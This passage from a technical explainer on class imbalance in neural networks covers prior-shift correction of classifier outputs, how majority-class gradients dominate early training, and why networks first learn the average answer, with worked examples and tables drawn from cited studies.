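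p > harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

When a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. This puts the boundary at 0.80, which gives the lowest total harm in the table. When a miss is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1% and the boundary returns to 0, because the harm ratio exactly cancels the imbalance ratio.

Richard and Lippmann also describe a probability threshold below which a system should give no answer. For example, if a wrong amount on a cheque costs more than a human check, a machine that reads cheques can send a digit to a person whenever no class has a high enough probability.

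### Correcting the outputs when class frequencies change

When the classes are more or less common in use than in training, the posterior probabilities are wrong. This is prior shift, which recent papers often call label shift. It is common in medicine, where researchers may train a classifier on equal numbers of patients with and without a disease that few people in the general population have.

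The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Each output contains the old class prior as a factor, so one can replace it with the new one:

1. Multiply each class's output by its new prior divided by its old prior.
2. Divide the results by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.

Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives gives the patient with x = 1 an 88% probability of being positive, but only 1% of people are positive where doctors use it. Multiplying each output by the ratio of its class's new prior to its old prior gives 0.88 × 0.01/0.50 = 0.0176 for positive and 0.12 × 0.99/0.50 = 0.2376 for negative. Dividing the first by the sum of both gives 6.9%, which is the probability a network trained on the real population would have given. Adding the logarithm of the same ratio to each logit has the same effect, and a training method called logit adjustment puts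 a similar term into the loss.

The new priors can come from data that contain no inputs. Richard and Lippmann suggest using health statistics for disease frequencies and word counts from text for speech recognition. They also report that dividing outputs by the training frequencies greatly reduced word errors in speech recognition, in their own experiments and in those of Bourlard and Morgan. Those systems multiplied the outputs for many short units of speech, so without the division they would have counted the training frequencies again with every unit.

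The rule requires p(x | class), the distribution of inputs within each class, to be the same in use as in training. Choosing training patients by their diagnosis meets this requirement if the patients chosen are typical of everyone with that diagnosis, but choosing them by their test results does not.

### Estimating the new frequencies from unlabelled data

Often nobody knows the new class frequencies, because the new examples have no labels. Averaging the network's outputs over the new data does not solve the problem, since each output still contains the old prior. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a procedure that alternates between the two unknowns:

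1. Start with the class priors from the training data as the estimate of the new priors.
2. Correct the network's output for every new example, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected outputs over all the new examples. This average is the next estimate of the priors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate stops changing.

The procedure is a case of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for fitting a model when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. Each round raises the probability of the new inputs under the estimated priors until the estimate settles.

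For example, suppose a network trained on equal classes outputs an 80% probability of being positive for inputs with a particular sign of the disease and 20% for inputs without it. The sign therefore appears in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. In the new data, 26% of inputs have the sign, so the average output is 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2, or about 36%. Correcting the outputs with this estimate and averaging again gives 27%, and the next two rounds give 22% and 18%. The estimate settles at 10%, which is correct because 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. The corrected probability for an input with the sign is then 31% instead of 80%.

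An older method solves that last equation directly. It uses labelled data to build a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns members of each true class to each predicted class. It then finds the class frequencies that would produce the decisions seen on the new data. The two methods agree in this example, but they can differ on real data because the older method uses only the network's decisions, not its confidence.

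Saerens and colleagues compared the methods on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with 20 input features and two classes. They trained networks on 500 examples of each class and tested them on sets of 1,000 in which the share of one class ranged from 10% to 90%, repeating the experiment ten times. When the true share was 10%, the EM procedure estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix method estimated 18.1%. Accuracy rose from 90.1% without correction to 93.6% with EM and 93.1% with the confusion matrix, while correction with the true priors gave 94.0%. The estimates were too close to 50% at both ends of the range, so the EM procedure corrected for only most of the shift.

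When the classes were still equally common in the test set, the EM correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first testing whether the class frequencies have changed. Their test compares the probability of the new inputs under the estimated priors with their probability under the training priors. The difference was significant in all ten repetitions for every test set with changed frequencies, and in none of the ten when the frequencies had not changed.

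They also used three medical datasets with only 50 training examples per class. In the test sets, 20% of cases belonged to the smaller class, which determines the last column of the table.

| Dataset | Accuracy without correction | With EM | With the true priors | Always the majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% | 80% |
| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% | 80% |
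| Liver disorders | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% | 80% |

EM correction raised accuracy on all three datasets, by eight or nine percentage points on two of them. But on diabetes and liver disorders, even correction with the true priors left the network less accurate than a classifier that always predicts the majority class. The networks' estimates must have been poor, because accurate posterior probabilities would have done at least as well as that classifier. Poor estimates are not surprising with 100 training examples, and changing the priors cannot fix them.

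In a separate test on Ringnorm, Saerens and colleagues reduced the training set from 1,000 examples to 100. The average gap between the network's outputs and the true posterior probabilities grew from about 0.11 to 0.20. The EM estimate of the frequency of a class that made up 20% of the test data rose only from about 22% to 24%, so moderate errors in the outputs had little effect on the estimated frequencies. The procedure fails if the network has learned nothing about the inputs and outputs the training frequency for all of them. Each corrected output then equals the current estimate, so the estimate never changes from its starting value.

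### Prior shift in deep networks

Modern deep networks often give probabilities that are too extreme, and these errors directly affect the EM procedure. According to Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*), the procedure is guaranteed to find the true priors only if the network's probabilities are correct for every class, not just the class it ranks first. Earlier work therefore adjusted the network's probabilities on labelled data before running EM, and Zhang and colleagues describe that combination as the best previous method.

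Their alternative, called LEIP, counts predicted labels instead of averaging probabilities. It takes its first estimate of the new priors from the predicted classes of the examples on which the network is most confident. It then goes through the remaining examples in order of decreasing confidence, correcting each output with the current estimate, adding the top-ranked class to the count and updating the estimate. Finally, it corrects all the examples again with the last estimate and recounts the labels. Each step uses only the top-ranked class, so the probabilities need not be accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that LEIP estimated the new frequencies better than EM on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, at several strengths of prior shift and with several ways of adjusting the probabilities.

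Networks can classify most images in these datasets confidently and correctly, and LEIP relies on this. Counting labels works less well when classes overlap. In the blood-test example with 1% positives, the best classifier labels only 15 of 10,000 people positive, so counting its labels would give a frequency of 0.15%, whereas averaging its posterior probabilities would give 1%. LEIP's advantage over EM on digits and photographs may therefore not extend to problems such as medical screening, where the evidence for a rare class is often ambiguous.

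Neither method helps if the classes themselves change. Suppose that botulism becomes more common among patients labelled "sick" while colds become less common. The typical sick patient then looks different, and a correction that changes only the overall share of sick patients would be wrong. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* addresses this case by treating each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and estimating the frequency of each subclass from unlabelled data. It still assumes that every subclass looks the same as before, which would be false if, for example, a new scanner altered every image.

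### Why trained networks depart from the theory

Networks sometimes learn rare classes poorly, although in theory a network that reached the lowest possible loss would have no difficulty with them beyond the shift in the log-odds. Lawrence, Burns and colleagues (1998), in *Neural network classification and prior class probabilities*, traced this difference to four assumptions in the theory: the network is large enough, training reaches the global minimum (the lowest loss that any setting of the weights can give), the training data are infinite, and the class frequencies in training match those in use.

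Prior shift violates the last assumption, and correcting the outputs can fix this. Violations of the other three assumptions affect what the network learns about the inputs.

In Richard and Lippmann's simulations, estimates of the posterior probability became less accurate when they reduced the hidden layer from 24 units to 12 or 4. A network that is too small cannot avoid errors on some inputs and, as with a single layer of weights, errors on a rare class usually add less to the loss.

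They also found that accuracy fell when they cut the training data from 4,000 examples per class to 3,000 or 1,000. Under imbalance, it is mainly the minority class that has too few examples. If the blood-test data contain 1,000 people, only about 10 are positive. The average of 10 values typically differs from the true mean by about 0.3, while the average of the 990 negatives differs by about 0.03. If a classifier uses the true mean of the positives, which is 1, its recall is just under 10%. If it uses an estimate of 0.7 and everything else is exact, recall is about 6%, and with an estimate of 1.3 it is about 13%.

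Lawrence and colleagues found that the problem often comes from training that does not reach the global minimum. They write that efficient training methods lead to suboptimal solutions on most practical problems. In the blood-test example, suppose training stops when the network has learned the overall frequency of positives but only half the strength of the evidence, so its log-odds rise by 1 instead of 2 for each unit of x. For its average output to equal 1%, the constant must be about −4.1, which puts the boundary at about x = 4.1. The network then finds roughly one positive in 1,000, whereas the fully trained network finds one in ten. With equal classes, the half-trained network would keep its boundary at 0 and find 84% of positives, as many as the fully trained one.

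To reduce the problem, Lawrence and colleagues introduced heuristics that they report worked well for classifying electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They note that the same heuristics are a simple way to adjust a network when some errors are more serious than others.

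## How the larger class dominates the gradient during training

A training step adds up the gradients of all the examples in a batch, so a class with more examples has more influence on the weights. In the first steps, this can make the network worse on the minority class even as its overall loss falls. This is partly why stopping training too early usually hurts performance on the minority class most.

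### One training step, class by class

The loss for a batch is a sum over examples, so its gradient is the sum of one part from each class. These parts are the per-class gradients.

Suppose a batch has 25 minority examples with the target 1 and 600 majority examples with the target 0, and an untrained network outputs 0.5 for all of them. With cross-entropy, each example pushes its logit in proportion to its target minus its output, which is +0.5 for a minority example and −0.5 for a majority example. These pushes add up to +12.5 from the minority class and −300 from the majority class, so the majority's total push is 24 times as strong.

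As in the delta rule, each example's push on a weight is its push on the output unit multiplied by the activity that the weight carries, which is always 1 for the bias. Suppose the output unit has one weight besides the bias, from a hidden unit whose activity is 0.6 for minority examples and 0.4 for majority examples. Higher activity is evidence for the minority class, so the weight should end up positive.

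| | Push on the bias | Push on the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minority examples | +12.5 | +7.5 |
| 600 majority examples | −300 | −120 |
| Total | −287.5 | −112.5 |

Instead, the weight falls. It would rise only if the hidden unit were more than 24 times as active for minority examples as for majority examples. If the bias and the weight start at zero and the learning rate is 0.01, the output after one step is 0.028 for minority examples and 0.035 for majority examples. This order is wrong because the negative weight lowers the output more for minority examples, where the hidden unit is more active.

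In the second step, each majority example pushes by only −0.035, for a total of −20.8, while each minority example pushes by +0.972, for a total of +24.3. The weight receives a push of about +6.2 and starts to rise. The network therefore starts to learn the difference between the classes only after it has learned to give nearly every example a low output, close to 4%, the best single answer for all of them.

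### Why the minority's error rises at first

Anand, Mehrotra and colleagues analysed how the larger class dominates the gradient in networks with a hidden layer in *An Improved Algorithm for Neural Network Classification of Imbalanced Training Sets* (1991), a technical report that became a journal article in 1993. They had noticed that error on the larger class dropped within a few iterations, while error on the smaller class jumped and then took thousands of iterations to come down.

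Their analysis assumes positive inputs, one hidden layer of sigmoid units and a single sigmoid output unit. The targets are 0.9 for the minority class and 0.1 for the majority class. The loss is squared error, except that an output beyond its target counts as having no error. Each iteration uses the whole training set. The argument has three steps:

1. The two classes push every weight in opposite directions. An example changes a weight into the output unit by the learning rate × (target − output) × output × (1 − output) × hidden activity. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so only the difference between target and output can be negative. It is positive for minority examples and negative for majority examples. For a weight into the hidden layer, the formula also includes the weight from that hidden unit to the output, which may be negative but is the same for every example.
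2. The two per-class gradients therefore point more than 90 degrees apart. Their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, contains only negative terms. A small step that follows one class's gradient alone raises the other class's loss.
3. The expected length of each gradient is roughly proportional to the size of its class. When the initial weights are small and random, all examples produce similar hidden activities and outputs, so the gradients within a class mostly add up instead of cancelling.

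With 25 minority examples and 600 majority examples, the majority's gradient is about 24 times as long as the minority's, so the total gradient points in almost the same direction as the majority's. In the two-weight example above, the gradients of the two classes are 171 degrees apart, so the first training step moves the weights in nearly the worst possible direction for the minority class.

The third step of the argument, unlike the first two, depends on the random starting weights. In this kind of network, the two classes' gradients stay more than 90 degrees apart as long as both classes have errors. Learning becomes possible because the majority class's gradient shrinks.

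### Why the error then falls slowly

Saturation of the output unit also slows the recovery. With squared error and a sigmoid output, the gradient from each example includes the factor output × (1 − output), which is close to zero when the unit is saturated, meaning its output is close to 0 or 1. After the first step, minority examples have outputs near 0, so their gradients are small when their errors are largest. Cross-entropy does not have this problem because its derivative cancels the factor.

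| Output for a minority example (target 0.9) | Push on the logit, squared error | Push on the logit, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.0088 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.90 |

(The squared-error column leaves out a constant factor of 2, as Anand and colleagues do.)

Saturation also limits how much a higher learning rate can help. Anand and colleagues trained one network on a task with 25 minority and 600 majority examples until it classified every training example correctly, and repeated this at different learning rates. The last column of the table gives the minority output that corresponds to the error they measured.

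| Learning rate | Iterations needed | Minority's mean squared error after one iteration | Corresponding output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 43,755 | 0.487 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 18,318 | 0.727 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 11,160 | 0.792 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 8,674 | 0.806 | 0.002 |
| 0.055 | 5,416 | 0.810 | 0.0002 |
| 0.065 | 7,939 | 0.810 | 0.00004 |
| 0.07 | 12,588 | 0.810 | 0.00002 |

Up to a rate of 0.055, larger steps more than made up for the deeper saturation. Beyond that, training slowed again, and at 0.07 it took more than twice as long as at 0.055.

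### A step that helps both classes

Anand and colleagues proposed changing the direction of the step by computing each class's gradient separately and moving the weights along the line that bisects the angle between the two downhill directions. Unless those directions are exactly opposite, this line is less than 90 degrees from both, so a small enough step lowers the loss for both classes.

Scaling both gradients to a length of 1 and adding them gives the bisecting direction. In the two-weight example, the result is a push of −0.07 on the bias and +0.14 on the weight, which moves the outputs of the two classes apart. Scaling removes the extra length that the majority's gradient gets from having more examples, so the opposing parts of the two gradients largely cancel, and the remainder comes from the difference between the classes.

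They tried two lengths for the step. One version uses the average length of the two per-class gradients, and the other uses the length that standard backpropagation would have used. They compared both with standard backpropagation on three tasks:

- Grid: points in 25 square clusters, with one interior cluster as the minority class.
- Speech: recordings of 11 vowel sounds, with the vowel in "hid" as the minority class.
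- Iris: measurements of three species of iris, with *Iris versicolor* as the minority class.

The table gives the range over five runs, each with different starting weights.

| Task | Minority and majority examples | Iterations, standard | Iterations, average length | Iterations, standard length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 25 and 600 | 19,532–43,755 | 147–388 | 116–869 |
| Speech | 45 and 450 | 1,910–2,340 | 170–282 | 100–383 |
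| Iris | 50 and 100 | 1,390–1,500 | 110–530 | 163–466 |

In the first grid run, standard backpropagation needed 43,755 iterations and the two new versions needed 147 and 116. The faster version's 377-fold speedup is the largest in the report, partly because the standard method was slower in this run than in the other four. The run also used a learning rate of 0.01, which was far from the best for standard backpropagation. At the best learning rate in the table, the standard method needed 5,416 iterations, still 37 to 47 times as many as the new versions needed at 0.01.

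Finding the bisecting direction adds negligible computation. On the speech task, it added 2.2 milliseconds to an iteration that took about four seconds. The experiments measured only how fast the networks fitted their training data, not how well they classified new examples. The speedup was largest on the task with the highest imbalance ratio, though the tasks also differed in difficulty, network size and stopping rule.

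### When gradient descent lowers the loss of both classes

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023) gave a more general account that does not assume sigmoid units or positive inputs. They use the term "minority initial drop" for the early fall in performance on the minority class.

Let g be the minority's gradient, G the majority's gradient and α the angle between them. A small full-batch step with learning rate η changes the minority's loss by about

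−η(|g|² + |g| |G| cos α)

A small gradient step lowers the smaller class's loss only if cos α > −|g|/|G|, where G and g are the larger and smaller classes' contributions to the gradient and α is the angle between them. At the start of training, |G|/|g| is roughly the imbalance ratio, so cos α must be greater than about −1 divided by that ratio.

| Imbalance ratio | Largest angle at which the minority's loss still falls |
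|---|---|
| 1:1 | 180° |
| 2:1 | 120° |
| 7:1 | 98° |
| 24:1 | 92° |
| 60:1 | 91° |

When the classes are balanced, almost any disagreement between their gradients is harmless. When the larger class outnumbers the smaller one 60 to 1, the smaller class's loss rises unless the two gradients are nearly perpendicular or point in similar directions.

Francazi and colleagues prove that if this condition holds at every step and the steps are small enough, gradient descent eventually reaches a point where the class's own gradient is close to zero. They also show that the condition is not just an artefact of the proof, since even for a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent can raise one class's loss while lowering the total.

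As a remedy, Francazi and colleagues propose per-class normalisation, which divides each class's gradient by its length before adding them. With two classes, the step has the same direction as the bisecting step of Anand and colleagues but a different length, and the method extends to any number of classes. For small steps, the minority's loss changes by about −η|g|(1 + cos α), where η is the learning rate, g is the minority's gradient and α is the angle between the two classes' gradients. The loss therefore falls at any angle below 180 degrees, whatever the imbalance ratio, but it may not reach its lowest possible value. Francazi and colleagues prove that it does only for losses in which a small gradient always implies a nearly minimal loss for each class.

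They tested full-batch training on CIFAR-10 images, using cross-entropy loss and ReLU units, which output zero when the sum of their inputs is negative and the sum itself otherwise. The test sets were balanced. In the table, "small" is a network with two convolutional layers, and VGG16 is a standard 16-layer image network.

| Classes (ratio) and network | Steps to 70% balanced accuracy: standard | Normalised | Best balanced accuracy: standard | Normalised |
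|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks and cars (7:1), small | 272 | 17 | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| Animals and vehicles (60:1), small | 2,200 | 122 | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| Trucks and cars (7:1), VGG16 | 580 | 200 | 81.0% | 88.8% |

At a class ratio of 60:1, recall on the majority class rose to 100% within the first epoch of standard training, while recall on the minority class fell to zero. Normalisation prevented this drop. Training ran for a fixed 1,500 to 3,500 steps, so part of the gap in final accuracy may reflect slower training rather than a worse eventual solution.

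The condition depends on the lengths of the gradients, not directly on the number of examples. A class that is hard to learn can have a long gradient even if it is no more common than the others. The lengths also change during training, so a correction based only on class sizes fits the first steps better than later ones.

### Why small batches add noise to the minority's direction

With small random batches, normalisation no longer prevents the drop, because imbalance affects the direction of the minority's gradient as well as its length.

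A class's average gradient in a batch is an estimate of its average gradient over the full training set. The random error in that estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples of that class in the batch. A batch of 64 at a ratio of 7:1 contains about 56 majority and 8 minority examples, so the minority's estimate has about √7, or 2.6, times as much random error. Scaling the estimate to a length of 1 doesn't remove the random error in its direction.

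The useful part of the scaled gradient is its component along the class's full-batch gradient. If the noise is not too large, Francazi and colleagues show that this component is about

1 − c/(number of examples of the class in the batch)

where c depends on how much the gradients of single examples vary. If c is 2 for both classes, the component is 1 − 2/56 = 0.96 for the majority and 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 for the minority. The majority therefore keeps an advantage even though both scaled gradients have the same length.

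To check this explanation, they enlarged the minority's scaled gradient just enough to make the two components equal, and the drop disappeared. This procedure is too slow for practical use because it requires regular calculations over the full training set. They also prevented the drop by putting equal numbers of examples from each class in every batch, which removes the difference in noise that comes from class size. For animals and vehicles at 60:1, the small network reached 70% balanced accuracy after about 1,540 steps with ordinary batches and 11 steps with balanced ones. Adding per-class normalisation to balanced batches reduced this to 5 steps, but on a task with 100 classes it increased the steps needed to reach a lower threshold of 10% from 140 to 210.

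### Early failure in deep networks

In *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, Ye, Zhan and Chao (2021) described the same pattern in a modern image network. They trained ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 5,000 images and the smallest had 50. For most of the early epochs, the network assigned most images of the smallest class to larger classes, and it fitted them only near the end of training. In a second experiment with two classes of 5,000 images and two of 50, the network misclassified every minority training image after 20 epochs.

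Ye and colleagues also found that the average gradient per image was much larger for minority classes than for majority classes. This is compatible with the findings of Anand and colleagues, who added up the gradients in each class instead of averaging them. In the two-weight example, the gradient from each minority example is 28 times as large as that from each majority example after the first step, although the two classes' total gradients are almost equal.

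They argue that these large gradients push the internal features of minority images too far, so that the network eventually memorises those images without learning to recognise new ones. To test this, they slowed learning on the majority classes by mixing the features of each majority image with those of another image during training, which makes the majority image harder to classify, while keeping its label unchanged. In the four-class experiment, this raised accuracy on balanced test data from 78.3% to 83.7%. The result fits their explanation but does not prove it, because mixing features could also reduce memorisation in other ways.

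In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) measured how much longer a network takes to learn a minority class. They reduced one CIFAR-10 class to 50 images, left the other nine at 5,000 each, and recorded when overall training accuracy and accuracy on the small class each reached 90%. With ResNet-18, accuracy on the small class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. The table shows how much extra training the small class needed to reach 90%, as a percentage of the time overall accuracy took.

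| Network | Parameters | 50 images | 500 images | 4,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 0% |

The delay was shorter in the largest networks but did not disappear. The percentages depend heavily on the accuracy threshold. When both accuracies had to reach 99%, the extra training for a class of 50 images fell to between 34% and 70% across the seven networks tested.

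Their theory explains why such a lag is easy to miss. If the minority's share of the loss is small enough, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss, except near points where the majority's gradient is zero. Training can be slow there because all the gradients are small. In one experiment, Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the majority alone and then on all the data, about 3% of which belonged to the minority. The second stage took 469 epochs but changed the weights by only 0.6% of their overall size.

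### Which findings apply to modern networks

The difference between the classes' total contributions to the gradient comes from summing the loss over examples, so it does not depend on the type of unit. Averaging the loss instead changes the step size but not the 24:1 ratio.

The proof that the classes always push in opposite directions is less general. It covers the weights into a single output unit fed by ReLU units, because ReLU units never output negative numbers. It does not cover deeper layers, where different examples can activate different units and an error can reach the same unit along paths with opposite signs. It also fails when inputs or activities can be negative, which is common because many networks centre them on zero. Francazi and colleagues' condition still applies to such networks, but one has to measure the angle between the class gradients instead of assuming that it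 exceeds 90 degrees.

Recent results on tabular data fit this distinction. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks on 30 two-class datasets. On most of them, recall on the minority class's training examples fell to zero in the early epochs before it rose. But on one dataset with clearly separated classes, the networks learned both classes at the same speed despite a 110:1 imbalance. This is consistent with the two classes activating mostly different units, which would make their gradients nearly perpendicular.

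The drop also did not occur on a dataset with a ratio of 111:1 but more than 1,290 minority examples, although the network still learned the minority class more slowly. It did occur on a dataset with only 7 minority examples and a much lower ratio. Noise in small batches could explain the difference. Mustapha and colleagues divided each dataset into roughly 32 to 100 batches, so a batch typically contained at least ten minority examples in the first dataset and none in the second.

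These networks were trained with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Adam scales the total gradient, in which the majority already outweighs the minority, so it does not prevent the drop. It does, however, outperform plain gradient descent on rare words in language models. Bachoc and colleagues found a similar relative delay with AdamW, a variant of Adam. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) reports comparable delays for simplified mathematical versions of several optimizers, but leaves open why some real optimizers that rescale gradients treat minority classes very differently.

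Saturation, by contrast, depends on combining sigmoid outputs with squared error, which most modern classifiers do not use. Experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Francazi and colleagues show that the drop still occurs with cross-entropy, but a stall of tens of thousands of iterations on 625 examples is not a good guide to how long recovery takes in a modern network.

Theories differ on how the delay grows with the imbalance ratio. Francazi and colleagues expect it to grow in proportion to the ratio, because the majority's gradient must shrink by that factor before the minority's is comparable in size. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) derives a delay that grows more slowly, with the square root of the ratio. Its model replaces the network with two layers of linear weights, and training can set each example's features freely. The model first learns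 to tell the majority classes apart, then to separate majority from minority classes, and finally to tell the minority classes apart.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis compared the model with a small convolutional network trained on four classes of MNIST digits, two with 100 images and two with 10. The network learned the three distinctions in the predicted order, by about steps 40, 150 and 183, but the intervals matched less well. At a ratio of 10, the model predicted times in the proportion 1 : 1.3 : 3.2, while the network's were about 1 : 3.8 : 4.6. An exact match was unlikely because the network used Adam and cross-entropy, whereas the model uses plain gradient descent and squared error. When they gave minority examples more weight in the loss, the network improved on all four classes together and had learned most of the distinctions by step 70.

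## Why networks first learn the average answer, and return to it on unfamiliar inputs

In the case with 25 minority and 600 majority examples, the network first learned to give nearly every input an output close to 4%. A constant output of 4% gives the lowest loss possible for a network that ignores its input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) calls this output the optimal constant solution. Networks tend to approach it early in training and often move back towards it on inputs unlike the training data.

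### The best answer that ignores the input

For N training examples with targets y₁ to y_N, the optimal constant solution is the single output c that minimises the average loss, (1/N) Σ loss(c, yᵢ). By the same argument as for a single input with varying targets, the best constant is the mean training target under squared error and the list of class frequencies under cross-entropy. If a network predicts both a number and the uncertainty in it, the best constant is the mean of the training targets together with their overall spread.

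When classes are imbalanced, a network can remove much of its loss by learning to output the same value for every input. Suppose 4% of examples are positive and an untrained network outputs 0.5 for everything. Its average squared error is 0.25. If it outputs 0.04 instead, the error falls by 85%, to 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038, although its output is still the same for both classes. With equal classes, 0.5 is already the best constant, so the network can lower its loss only by using the input.

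### Why strong correlations come first

Much of the theory of early learning concerns deep linear networks, which have hidden layers but only linear units. A single layer of weights could compute any function that such a network can, but the deep network learns differently because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other layers. If all the weights start small, learning begins slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

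Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated how this learning proceeds. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a table of numbers into separate components. Each component of the input-output correlation matrix links one pattern of input activity to one pattern of output activity, and its singular value, s, measures the strength of that link in the training data.

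Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and that the starting weights have a special form, so that the components grow independently. The strength of a component in the network, u, then grows at the rate

2u(s − u)/τ

where τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate rises. Growth is slow while u is close to zero and stops when u reaches s. The time needed is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong correlations before weak ones.

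Suppose a training set contains two items, A in 90% of presentations and B in 10%. Each item has its own input unit and output unit, which are 1 for that item and 0 for the other (one-hot coding). The average product of A's input and output units is 0.9, the average for B's is 0.1, and the other input-output pairs average 0. The matrix of these averages therefore has one component per item, with singular values of 0.9 and 0.1.

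The input units in this example do not have equal variance. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, give a version of the solution that covers this case. If a is the fraction of an item's correct output that the network has learned, the time it takes to grow from a₀ to a is

(τ/2s) × ln[a(1 − a₀) / (a₀(1 − a))]

If both items start from the same value, the logarithm is the same for both, so B takes exactly 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as long. The table gives the times in units of τ for a starting value of 0.001.

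| Fraction learned | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 23.5 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 34.5 |
| 90% | 5.1 | 45.5 |

B would also take nine times as long as A to learn in a network with a single layer of weights, but with the hidden layer, B lags further behind A during training. When A is half learned, B is 7% learned in the single-layer network and only 0.2% in the deep one.

A narrow hidden layer can make the delay permanent. A linear network with fewer hidden units than components learns only the strongest components, however long it trains. With one hidden unit, the network in this example would learn A but never B.

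### How biases and shared features produce the average answer

The network in the example learns B slowly, but it does not output A when given B. The two items share no input units, so training on A leaves the response to B unchanged. To output A for every input, the network needs a component that is active for both items. Rubruck and colleagues show that a bias term is enough, even if it starts at zero.

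Suppose each output unit has a bias. The bias changes quickly from the first step, while the weights change slowly because their gradients start small. Each bias moves toward the average target of its unit, which is 0.9 for A's unit and 0.1 for B's. After three time units, the biases have covered about 95% of that distance and the weights have hardly grown, so the network outputs about 0.86 for A and 0.10 for B, whichever item it receives. For more than ten further time units, it still outputs a higher value for A than for B on both items, until the weights are large enough to separate them.

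A bias in the hidden layer acts more slowly, because its effect passes through output weights that start small. Like an input unit that is always on, it strengthens the constant component, which links the average input to the average output. Rubruck and colleagues prove that this component has the largest singular value, so the network learns it fastest, when two conditions hold for both the inputs and the targets. Every pair of examples must have positive similarity, and every example must have the same total similarity to the whole dataset.

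They also solved a small imbalanced case exactly. One example appears twice as often as the other, and the rare example has two labels instead of one, an artificial choice that makes the exact solution possible. The average target is 2/3 for the common example's label and 1/3 for each of the rare example's labels. Early in training, the network's outputs lean strongly towards the common example. Competition between the class gradients predicts the same early failure, but the exact solution also describes what the network outputs during this period.

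When inputs resemble each other, the features they share can act as a bias. If every image in a dataset has bright pixels in the centre, the network can use the weights on those pixels to produce the average answer. In the theory, a large shared component in the inputs strengthens the constant component just as an input unit that is always on does.

The design of a network also affects whether it learns the average first. *Early learning in large residual networks* (2026) analyses a theoretical model that starts by learning the constant part of the target under one choice of settings. Under another choice, the model's output has no constant part, and the model learns the linear part first.

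### Tests on image networks

Rubruck and colleagues looked for the same stage in convolutional networks with ReLU units. They chose eight MNIST digits at random and gave each one several labels arranged in a hierarchy. Broad labels were more common because each applied to more digits than a narrow label did. The average answer therefore gives the broad labels the highest outputs, even for digits that do not have them.

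At first, the networks' outputs changed in the same way for every digit and came close to the average answer. They separated the digits only later. For a period, the networks also wrongly assigned broad labels, as the average answer would. Rubruck and colleagues found that outputs also approached the average early in training on CIFAR-10 photographs and on CelebA, a collection of faces with 40 labelled attributes, some much more common than others. The same happened with two MNIST digits at a ratio of 2:1, under both squared error and cross-entropy.

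To test the role of shared features, Rubruck and colleagues removed all the bias terms from the networks. On ordinary MNIST images, the networks still moved towards the average answer early in training. They then built an "orthogonal" version of the dataset by placing each digit class in its own part of a larger image, so that images from different classes had no active pixels in common. Networks trained on these images no longer moved towards the average early on.

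This result and measurements of the images themselves both fit the theory. In MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the largest component of the similarities between images was nearly constant across images, as it would be if one input unit were always on. But the orthogonal dataset also made the task easier, because a digit's position alone revealed its class. The experiment does not separate the effect of this additional clue from the effect of removing the overlap.

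### The same pattern in human learners

Ten people learned a version of the hierarchical task over three days. In each trial, they saw one of eight planets and tried to choose three plants that belonged to it, repeating the trial with full feedback until they were correct. Early in training, participants became worse at rejecting broad-level plants that did not belong to the planet. Convolutional networks and linear networks with biases showed the same drop, but linear networks without biases did not. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

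The cause could be different in people. Participants earned a bonus point for each plant they chose correctly on the first attempt, and a plant that belongs to more planets is more often correct. Someone who had not yet learned the planets could therefore have chosen the common plants deliberately. Rubruck and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of a bias-like mechanism from that of similarities among the planets.

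### Limits of the linear theory

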